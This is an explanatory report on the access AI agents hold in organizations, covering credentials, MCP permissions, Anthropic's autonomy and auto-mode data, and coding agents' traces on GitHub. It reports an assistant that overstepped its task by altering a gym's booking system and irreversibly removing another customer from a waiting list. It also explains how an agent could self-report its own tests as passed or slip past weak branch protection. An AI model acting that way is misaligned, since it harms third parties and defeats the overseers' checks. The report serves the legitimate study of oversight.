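# The access that deployed AI agents hold inside organizations, 2024 to 2026

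## What standing access is and how an AI agent gets it

An AI agent is a language model equipped with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or calling other software. Since 2024, companies and public bodies have connected agents to their code, cloud systems, payment accounts, customer records and administrative workflows, and some of these agents can make changes in them. How well an agent does this work depends on its model, but it can do the work only if it has permission.

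Standing access stays in force between tasks until someone withdraws it, whereas access for one task lapses when the task ends. Much of an AI system's footing in an institution rests on standing access. Its footing is the position it holds there, judged by what it may change, how widely, under what supervision and how easily the institution can remove it. People and firms often hold power through their position too. A company treasurer, for example, can move the company's money because the company appointed her, and she loses that ability on the day it takes her name off the bank mandate, however good she is at finance.

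### How text comes to change things

A language model only produces text, so it relies on another program to read that text and act on it. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it expects. When a request needs a tool, the model produces a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The surrounding program, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. Anthropic's announcement of the feature, *Claude can now use tools*, includes the example of the plain command "cancel subscription", which the model converts into a call to the relevant software.

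Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) reserves the term "agent" for a model that directs its own process, planning, acting, observing the result, and adjusting in a loop until it finishes or needs a person's input.

Anthropic opened tool use to developers as a public beta in April 2024. By 31 May, all Claude 3 models on Google's cloud supported it (Bardoliwalla, 2024, *Anthropic’s Claude 3 Opus and tool use are generally available*). Developers still had to write separate code for each system they connected. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard meant to replace that work. An MCP server is a small program that offers tools to agents through the protocol. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* came with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, the code-hosting service GitHub and the database Postgres, among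 others. Willison (2024) explained that day, in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, that these first servers ran on the user's own computer beside the Claude desktop app. Anthropic presented the protocol mainly as a way to bring information to models, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic open-sources protocol for connecting AI models to datasets and tools* (2024) pointed out that models could also modify the data in connected applications. Anthropic has since given the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation.

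### One expense claim, step by step

To illustrate an agent at work, Anthropic describes an employee who asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Suppose her company's expense software is accessible through an MCP server.

An employee types a request to file an expense claim and attaches photographs of the receipts. The agent's harness then requests a list of available tools from the server. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server may tailor this list to the caller's permissions, so it can leave out the tool for approving claims if the agent is only allowed to submit them.

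The model reads the first receipt and produces a tool call with the vendor, the amount and the category. The harness can then hold the call back. Anthropic's apps let users choose "always allow", "needs approval" or "block" for each action. Model Context Protocol (2024), the protocol's first version, already said that there "SHOULD" be a human in the loop who can deny tool calls. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, and the protocol lets each application decide how to involve the user.

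The harness then attaches a credential to the call. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system that the holder may act. For servers that agents reach over the web, the authorization rules in the Model Context Protocol (2025) require a token with every request, even within a single session. A server on the employee's own machine instead takes its credentials from the environment, which in practice means that machine's settings.

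The server then checks that the token is valid, that it is meant for this server, and that its scopes (the operations it covers) include submitting a claim. It rejects an invalid or expired token with error 401. If the token is valid but its scopes are too narrow, the server returns error 403 with a list of the scopes required, and the harness can then request a token with wider scopes, asking the user if necessary. Authorization is optional in the protocol, and a server built without it makes none of these checks.

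If the check succeeds, the expense system records the claim unless one of its own rules blocks it. In Anthropic's example, a hotel charge exceeds the nightly cap. The model receives the error as text, and Claude might pause to ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

The last step is the log entry. The protocol recommends that the agent's side log its tool use, and the expense system may keep its own record. The name in that record depends on which credential the agent used. If it used the employee's password, the record shows the employee's name.

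The permission check only compares a token with an operation, so nothing in this sequence tests whether the employee wanted this particular claim. Some systems do not repeat the check for each operation. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries warn of designs that check an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and then keep relying on that approval. An attacker who later takes over one component of such a system gains all the permissions the agent had at start-up.

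### Where an agent's permissions come from

The simplest way for an agent to get standing access is to use a person's. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under her account can open and delete whatever she can. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this set-up as common and adds that people often give agents their personal and work passwords too. This access lasts as long as the account or password does. The user can end it by removing the agent or changing the password, and the employer can end it by disabling the account, which also locks out the employee.

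*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a cleaner way for an agent to borrow a user's access, using a token that names both the user who delegated the authority and the agent acting on it. Every later system can then tell the two apart. On Microsoft's platform, an agent can exchange the user's token for one that carries both identities, and it can access only what the user is allowed to access and has consented to share.

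The second source is a service account, which belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. The agent acts under its own authority, with nobody signed in. On Microsoft's platform, users consent to delegated permissions, while an administrator grants application permissions and is the one who can revoke them. A service account has no natural end such as a resignation or a retirement. Its access can also continue after a token expires, because software that still holds the account can request another. A thread on a Google forum, *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, cites a maximum life of 43,200 seconds, or twelve hours, for certain service-account tokens.

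Many developers give the agent a static API key instead of a token. The key is a long string that lets anyone who has it use the service. NIST calls long-lived keys and tokens "often the fastest way" to get an agent working, and notes that people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

The third source is an OAuth grant. OAuth is the standard behind the screen where a user lets an outside app connect to, say, her email account. When she agrees, the app receives an access token, which it shows with each request, and often a refresh token. Watson (2026), in *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, defines the refresh token as a credential for obtaining new access tokens "without prompting the user". According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a key requirement behind OAuth 2.0 was that access could continue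 while the user was absent.

Each service decides how long a grant lasts, because OAuth 2.0 sets no rule on when refresh tokens expire, according to the IETF's 2025 version of the same draft. According to a summary of Google's policy by the software vendor Unified.to, a refresh token can stop working when the user revokes it, after six months without use, or, if it covers Gmail, when the user changes their password. An agent that runs every week never reaches the inactivity limit. Spotify's *Introducing refresh token expiration* (2026) set a stricter rule, giving refresh tokens a fixed life of six months, after which the user must sign in and confirm the connection again. The newest version of MCP, from July 2026, explains how agents can request refresh tokens. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, connects this to agents that continue "operating long after the initial user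 interaction".

Security specialists largely agree that an agent should have the least access its task needs and that this access should lapse afterwards. The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of research, covers designs in which a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out each permitted operation, so that the agent never has a reusable key. But it is hard to know in advance what a task needs, partly because people use agents when they cannot or do not want to spell out every step. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask industry how to set minimum privileges when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable". NIST was still working on its guidance in August 2026. Until there is a good answer,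 it is more convenient to grant broad access that nobody has to revisit.

### Levels of access

Permissions differ in kind as well as in source. Five levels cover most arrangements:

- Read: the agent can look at records but cannot alter them.
- Propose: the agent drafts a change, and a person puts it into effect. A pull request, a proposed change to a body of code that takes effect when someone merges it, is the usual case in software.
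- Write with approval: the agent makes the change itself after a person agrees.
- Write without approval: the agent makes the change and no person sees it first. Many products call this setting auto-approve.
- Grant access to others: the agent can create accounts, issue credentials or widen permissions, possibly its own.

An agent rarely has the same level of access for every action. Anthropic gives the example of a user who always lets Claude read her calendar but wants to approve each invitation before Claude sends it.

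The step from proposing to writing with approval is larger than it looks, because the agent gains the credential it needs to finish the job. Often only a setting in the harness then holds it back, so one click can move it to the next level without any new grant from the system it changes. Anthropic and NIST both warn that people who face constant approval prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's coding product therefore shows the whole plan at the start and asks for approval once, which saves attention but means that the person no longer judges each action separately. The six agencies add that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

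They would also bar agents from changing their own privileges. Microsoft partly does this by blocking agent identities from a set of high-risk permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface to its business software.

### What counts as evidence

Statements about AI in organizations often confuse five facts: how many licences a firm has bought, how many people have the tool available, how many use it, what it is permitted to do, and what changes it has made. Suppose a firm buys 5,000 licences for an assistant and connects it to the expense system for 400 employees, 90 of whom use it. An administrator can look up whether the assistant has permission to submit expense claims or only read them. The changes made are the claims it has actually filed, some possibly without anyone's approval. The number of licences doesn't show how many claims the assistant has filed, or whether it has filed any.

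In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for the bookings but had not explicitly approved that method, and the assistant could not undo the removal.

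Five questions establish an agent's footing in any given organization:

1. What can the agent change?
2. Across how many systems?
3. With whose approval?
4. For how long?
5. How does removal work?

The fifth is easy to underestimate because withdrawing one permission may not remove the agent. An employee can revoke an OAuth grant while a service account for the same agent stays active. If several people or agents have delegated authority to a shared agent, revoking one delegation may leave the others intact. VERA, one of the systems in the research survey, deliberately keeps a shared agent available as long as one independent line of authorization remains valid. Removal can also leave accounts behind. Microsoft tells administrators that the user accounts of orphaned agents can no longer sign in but do not appear as disabled or deleted, and must be deleted manually.

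## What large samples of agent actions show

An investigator has to ask those five questions one organization at a time. A company that supplies the model sees tool calls from thousands of customers' agents, but little of the context around each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses such calls to estimate how much change agents cause and how closely people watch them.

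### A sample of 998,481 tool calls

The study uses two sources of data. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session, so it examined each call individually, along with the instructions and conversation that preceded it. The second source is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but they cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

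Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the customers' data, so Claude classified each call. It estimated whether a person was involved, whether the agent worked under some safeguard, and whether the action was reversible. It also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means an error would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the scores in between, so they are better for comparing actions than for judging a single one. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 and 7.6.

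About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. The rest were spread thinly over many kinds of work, and business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, overstates the gap, since about half of the calls fell outside software engineering.

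### Calls, deployments and harm

Claude judged only 0.8% of the 998,481 calls in the sample irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. By the same calculation, roughly 200,000 calls came from agents with no apparent safeguard, and roughly 270,000 had no apparent human involvement. The sample is only part of the traffic on one supplier's API.

The headline percentages don't show how many of the 8,000 irreversible calls went ahead with nobody involved. If people supervised irreversible calls as often as the others, the number would be about 2,200. It would be lower if customers took more care over actions they can't undo, and higher if many of these calls came from automated mailing systems that nobody watches.

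The share of calls that are irreversible is also a poor guide to the share of deployments that take irreversible actions. Suppose a software firm's agent makes 500 calls to fix a bug, and each one reads or edits files that the firm can restore. A retailer's agent makes four calls to answer a complaint: it looks up the order, reads the returns policy, drafts a reply and sends it. Sending the reply is the only irreversible call of the 504, or about 0.2%, but it means that one of the two deployments took an irreversible action. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents work with long chains of calls, such as repeated file edits.

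Counts of calls measure harm even less directly. An email with the wrong date and the deletion of an archive each count as one call. Steps that look harmless on their own can also cause harm together. For example, an agent might change a delivery address and then mark the order as ready, and a clerk could reverse either step only until the truck leaves. Anthropic says it cannot reconstruct from the API data how separate actions combine. It also leaves out groups of similar actions that involve too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use confined to one customer would not appear in its results.

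Some errors may instead overstate the risk. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests, so several of the riskiest-looking groups in the sample may have had no real-world effect.

### What human involvement amounts to

The 73% figure is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words without that person directing the agent, as when an agent moderates a user's message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, but notes that a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, outside the part of the system that Anthropic can observe.

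People are also less involved when the work is harder. They had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that this is because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more autonomy.

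The Claude Code data support the second reason. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approve, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), and more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents, with new users checking each action in advance and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures are averages over many people, and the users who auto-approve most may not be the ones who interrupt most. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approve must come from people changing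 the default.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In about 12% of the stops that Anthropic classified, Claude was asking for missing credentials or access, and in 11% it was asking for confirmation before acting. A user who answers a request for credentials with a password expands what the agent can access.

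Six months after the study, Anthropic changed the default permission mode in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026 unless the user had chosen another setting. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can write without the user's approval in auto mode, but a second model, called the classifier, reviews its actions, with some exceptions.

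A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, gives the company's reasons. Users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though they rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt until someone deletes the rule. Of those users, 5% had allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything on the machine.

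Anthropic also ran an experiment testing whether people catch dangerous commands. A research contractor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks, and partway through each session the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers let through, and the testers blocked six that auto mode missed. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

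This finding should be discounted slightly because Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were working on a contractor's set-up, where they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. People might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. But 华尔街见闻 also reports a comparison from real use in May and June 2026, limited to sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not clearly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means about as harmful as deleting records from a live database, or worse. Since users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work.

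A person can be involved and still add little independent judgment, even on questions that call for expertise. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where more than one choice was reasonable, the researchers randomly assigned the option that the agent would favor, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the analysts' own preferences can't explain so much agreement. So even if people really were involved in 73% of calls, they would not have decided all of them for themselves.

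### Tools that read and tools that act

Anthropic's figures cover only its own models. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) looks across suppliers by counting tools instead of calls. Merlin Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, searched GitHub and the public registry Smithery for MCP servers and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates and entries that were not working servers with clearly described tools left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

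Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets or querying a database. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and simulations, analyze or plan. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing files, sending emails or steering drones. To check the sorting, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labeled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

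A published tool may have no users, so Stein estimated use from downloads. Monthly figures came from NPM and PyPI, two public registries from which programmers install software, and were available for 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. Action tools made up only 36% of the collection, so developers were installing them disproportionately often. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

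Downloads have serious gaps as a measure of use. They count installations, and an agent may call an installed tool a thousand times or never. A firm that installs the same server on a fresh virtual machine every night can add thirty downloads a month, while a firm that installs it once and uses it all year adds one. The count also omits connectors that users switch on inside a chatbot such as Claude, most servers that run remotely, and copies that companies keep on private mirrors. Large organizations may well prefer these forms. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run in routine production.

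The 65% also depends on how Stein assigned downloads to tools. Each installation of a server counts as one use of every tool on it, so a server with one tool for reading and one for writing adds equally to both categories, even if the agent only reads. Browser control counts as action, though an agent can browse web pages without changing them. Download counts also don't show what an agent is permitted to do. Stein notes that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures it, not on which tools it has.

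The 65% figure for action tools is therefore compatible with the 0.8% figure for irreversible calls. Editing a file is an action, but in most software projects it is easy to undo. Software also accounts for 90% of server downloads in Stein's data, a larger share than it has in Anthropic's.

Stein estimated the stakes by matching tools to occupations and using a US Department of Labor survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect others. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration, with finance as the main exception. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools usually handled less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for instance, could process images but not authorize prescriptions. The sample includes only public tools, and a hospital that builds its own connector to its prescription system has no reason to publish it. The data are therefore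 least complete for the tools whose mistakes would do the most harm.

### What the products allow, and what their makers disclose

Products also limit autonomy through the choices they offer the customer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and rated their autonomy on a five-level scale based on the user's role. The user directs the work as an operator at level 1, is a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3 and an approver at level 4, and only observes at level 5.

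Chat assistants mostly sat at levels 1 to 3, because they perform one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents reached levels 4 and 5, and some gave users little chance to intervene once a task had begun. On business platforms, an employee designing an agent works closely with the software, at levels 1 or 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, and an incoming email or a database change can trigger it. The marketing-software company HubSpot's platform requires approval for agents' actions by default, but the designer can turn this off, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

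These ratings are close to the highest autonomy that customers can enable. The researchers assessed the most capable version of each agent that a customer could readily set up. The index included only agents with write access to a computer and at least level 2 autonomy, and it excluded specialized agents and those that companies build for their own use. It can therefore show that a firm could run an agent at level 5 with an ordinary product, but not how many firms do.

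Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could work autonomously but had no documented stop option. On some business platforms, customers could stop a single misbehaving agent only by stopping every agent at once or withdrawing the whole deployment. Twelve of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the customer hit a usage limit.

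Disclosure about safety was worse. The researchers looked for eight kinds of information on safety, evaluation and social impact for each agent, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, a report on how the developer had tested the agent and not just the model inside it. The difference matters because an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight categories. Among agents for business workflows, which are the most likely to hold standing access to company records, 66% of the entries were empty.

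Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did not test the agents themselves, so an empty entry doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the record, and only four companies sent substantive comments. Still, a manager deciding whether to give one of these agents write access would often have found no published test results.

### Whether organizations set the pace

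A common reading of such data is that agents have broad but shallow access. They do a lot of low-risk, reversible work, mainly in software, and usually with a person involved in some way. One explanation is that organizations are slow to change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that society's transformation will be held back by "the speed of human and organizational change more than progress in capabilities", though they call the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They give the example of medicine, where clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks, even if AI sped up drug discovery. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that a technology spreads through society much more slowly than inventors improve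 it.

A survey that Stein cites fits this view. In it, 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

In its February study, Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped with each release. It grew smoothly instead, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. Anthropic also cites an estimate by the research group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

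The comparison with METR is weaker than it looks, as Anthropic partly concedes. METR's five hours is the time a person would need for the task, while the 45 minutes is how long the agent ran. A model might finish a five-hour job in ten minutes, so a short turn may have ended because the work was done. Succeeding half the time in a test where mistakes do no real damage is also a weak reason to give an agent access to a production database. A manager who withholds access because of that success rate is responding to the model's reliability, which is itself a capability. The behavior of Anthropic's own staff is consistent with this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

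Most Claude Code data describe individuals, which also limits their value as evidence about organizations. A programmer can turn on auto-approve without rewriting her employer's procedures. In August 2026, many users didn't even have to make that choice, because Anthropic changed the starting mode for them. They already relied on the tool heavily, averaging 20 hours a week in a separate Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. So in software, at least, an agent's freedom to act can grow much faster than institutions usually change.

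Outside software, agents may be spreading more slowly because of limits in the technology or because organizations are slow to adopt it. Programmers can run an agent's code and see whether it works, which makes it easier to trust the agent and catch its mistakes. In law, medicine or finance, checking the result may take as much expertise as producing it. Kapoor and colleagues themselves see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, which is a limit of the technology as much as of the institutions using it. If capability is the constraint, agents should gain write access in these fields soon after a markedly better model appears. If organizations are the constraint, access should lag by years. Anthropic's API sample covers only late 2025 and early 2026, which is too short a period to tell.

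The argument about organizations is strongest for the first grant of access, because someone with authority has to decide that an agent may hold a credential for, say, the payroll system, however capable the model is. It is much weaker for what happens afterwards, because a changed default can remove the remaining check without any decision by the organization.

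## Coding agents in software repositories

Outsiders can best check what agents do in software, because code repositories keep a dated record of every change and millions of them are public. These records are fairly reliable on who wrote a change but much less so on who decided to accept it.

### From an edit to a release

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix invoices that print the wrong date. The agent searches the code, edits a file and runs the tests, repeating these steps until the tests pass. It works on a copy of the code, on her laptop or a rented machine, so its edits don't affect customers yet. The harness may ask her to confirm each edit or command, unless she has switched on auto-approve.

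The agent then saves its changes as a commit, which records an author, a date and a message. It puts the commit on a branch, a separate line of work, and uploads the branch to GitHub. It opens a pull request, which asks to merge the branch into the main branch, from which the shop builds its live site. Automated tests run again, a colleague reads and approves the change, and someone merges it. A release then puts the merged code into use. Some teams release by hand every few weeks. Others run a program that deploys each merge within minutes, so the merge is a person's last chance to stop a bad change.

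On GitHub, anyone with write access can push a change straight to the main branch unless an administrator protects it. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the administrator can require a set number of approvals, an approval from the designated owner of the affected code, or an approval from someone other than the person who pushed the latest version. The administrator can also require a pull request without requiring anyone to approve it, which lets a developer or her agent open one and merge it at once. With auto-merge on, GitHub merges a pull request as soon as it meets the requirements. If the only requirements are automated tests, nobody has to look at the change after the agent submits it.

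The tests are a weaker safeguard than they appear. GitHub accepts a skipped test as if it had passed. Unless the administrator has named the one app whose reports count, any person or program with write access can also report a test's result, so an agent could report that its own change had passed.

GitHub exempts administrators from branch protection by default. The exemption also applies to an agent that works through an administrator's account, because GitHub checks the account and can't detect who is using it.

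GitHub holds its own product, the Copilot cloud agent, to stricter limits. The agent can push to only one branch, and it can't approve or merge pull requests. A person has to do that. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the person who requested a change can't approve it. Otherwise a developer could have the agent write the code and then approve it herself, and the record would show an author and a reviewer even though only one person took part.

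GitHub can run scripts called workflows whenever new code arrives, for example to test it. By default, a person must click a button before workflows run on Copilot's changes. An administrator can also remove that step, which lets workflows run the agent's code before anyone has reviewed or merged it. GitHub warns that this code may then gain write access to the repository or reach the passwords and keys stored there.

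These settings stay until an administrator changes them, so a single decision to allow auto-merge covers every later code change. Removing the agent is simple if it has its own bot account and harder if it uses a developer's account.

### Agent traces in public projects

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for signs of coding agents and estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% had adopted them by 21 February 2026 (*Agentic Much?*, 2026). Robbes and colleagues' follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), covers 12,794 projects that started after 29 August 2025. At least 71.8% had traces of an agent, compared with 26.5% of the older projects when the team measured them again in April.

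The 71.8% combines several kinds of trace. Of the new projects, 48.2% contained files meant for an agent, such as CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Claude Code. Another 11.8% had no such file but named one in .gitignore, the list of files that developers keep out of the shared repository. A further 11.8% had neither, but some of their commits or pull requests credited an agent. About a quarter of projects with agent files show no agent commits. The team's high estimate of 76.2% is based on this finding and assumes that agent commits go undetected equally often in projects without agent files.

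A trace may only mean that someone tried an agent once, so Robbes and colleagues also measured what share of each project's commits were AI-assisted. They report that more than a fifth were AI-assisted in 41.2% of all the new projects. That figure appears to cover only the 6,169 new projects with agent files, because 23% of the projects in the same breakdown had no AI-assisted commits, which is the rate for that group. Their other counts imply that the figure for all the new projects is about 27%. Among older projects with agent files, the figure comparable to the 41.2% was 21.1%.

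Agents are probably less common in new software generally than in this sample. To qualify, a project needed at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and the new projects had at most about seven months to reach those thresholds. An agent makes that much easier, as Robbes and colleagues acknowledge, so the rule favors projects that used one. Many of the new projects were tools for AI agents. One developer started 110 repositories with agent traces, more than Microsoft did in the same period.

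Established projects have changed more slowly, but many now include instructions for coding agents. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active repositories in October 2026 and found agent instructions at the top level of 26.3% of them. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), the share was 59.6%. An instruction file shows that somebody expected an agent to work in the repository, but not how much work it did.

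### How agents escape detection

Besides files, researchers look for commit messages that name an agent as co-author, branch names that agents use (OpenAI's Codex starts them with "codex/"), and accounts that belong to agents. Agent work that leaves no trace is a larger problem than false positives, which are rare. Claude Code signs its commits by default, but developers can turn this off, and some commit the agent's work by hand. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) also reports instruction files that forbid the agent to sign under any circumstances.

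Among the instruction files in Zarzycki's census with rules on commit messages, more prohibited crediting the AI (7.4%) than required it (3.5%). For pull requests, more required disclosure (5.7%) than prohibited it (1.9%). Two projects that use agents equally can therefore have quite different records of that use.

Counts of agent activity also depend on where researchers look. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to autumn 2025. Searching only for Anthropic's address in the author field, a common shortcut, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. A count based on pull requests missed 79% of the projects where Claude Code had left commits. Codex, by contrast, was almost absent from commits but led an independent count of pull requests.

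Indirect evidence suggests that a lot of agent work still goes unnoticed. The median commit with no sign of an agent added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly write three times as much and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits. The median signed agent commit grew only from 30 lines to 42. If commits were larger simply because developers of young projects add whole files, signed agent commits should have grown about as much as the others. The suspicion is therefore reasonable, although nobody has checked those commits one by one.

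### The Coding Agents Index

More recent figures come from Amplifying, a firm that tracks agents' public output and publishes the Coding Agents Index. The December edition of its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub at two moments in late November. Claude Code had marked 16.9% of them, and all agents together had marked 17.8%. In a separate count of all pull requests created in one day, Claude Code's share was 17.5%. The index also attributes 225.8 million commits and pull requests since early 2025 to 22 agents. Claude Code accounts for 83% of these, and Claude Code, Cursor and Replit Agent together account for 94%.

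The 83% figure combines different units. Amplifying mostly counts commits for Claude Code, pull requests for Codex, each of which may contain many commits, and the automatic save after every prompt for Replit. Counting only pull requests puts Codex ahead, with 5.1 million to Claude Code's 4.2 million. But that comparison is also doubtful, because Amplifying calls the 4.2 million its softest figure, and elsewhere its index lists 1.9 million pull requests opened by Claude Code in a single week.

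The sample of 1,990 pull requests would have a margin of error under two points if it were drawn at random, but it comes from two moments in one month. For October, Amplifying found agent marks on 30.1% of public pull requests in 32 programming languages. Amplifying's figure and the sample's have different bases, but the gap between them is still too wide to ignore. The sample also shows a smaller share for Claude Code's rivals than the weekly counts do. In the weekly counts, Codex, Cursor and Devin (an agent from Cognition) together open about one pull request for every five by Claude Code, while in the sample all the other agents together have about one for every nineteen.

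Pull requests from two agents nearly disappear from Amplifying's index. GitHub's Copilot agent opened about 43,000 a week in early May and 170 in the last full week of November, after falling 99% in four weeks. Google's agent Jules opened 230,000 in the month of May and 9 in that same November week. Amplifying treats the Copilot agent's decline as real because it counts pull requests from that agent's own account rather than estimating them, while its text still describes Jules as "the quiet riser". More likely, the index stopped detecting both agents' pull requests. Unrelated companies' products rarely collapse in the same month, and Amplifying lost its signal for Codex in a similar way in November 2025, until it found a replacement.

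Amplifying's *Methodology* also says that its estimates can vary by 30 to 40% between measurements. That variation could account for some of the growth reported in Amplifying's August edition (2026), where the total was 136.1 million, up by two thirds in a little over three months. The index does support the claim that Claude Code leaves far more public traces than any other agent. These data can't show how much of that lead reflects use and how much reflects the fact that Claude Code usually signs its work.

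### Who reviews an agent's work

Amplifying examined 268 merged agent pull requests in repositories that an organization owned or that had at least ten stars. A person other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. The sample is small enough that the true share could easily be 38% or 50%. The figure appears in the December edition, but the pull requests date from 30 July to 28 August.

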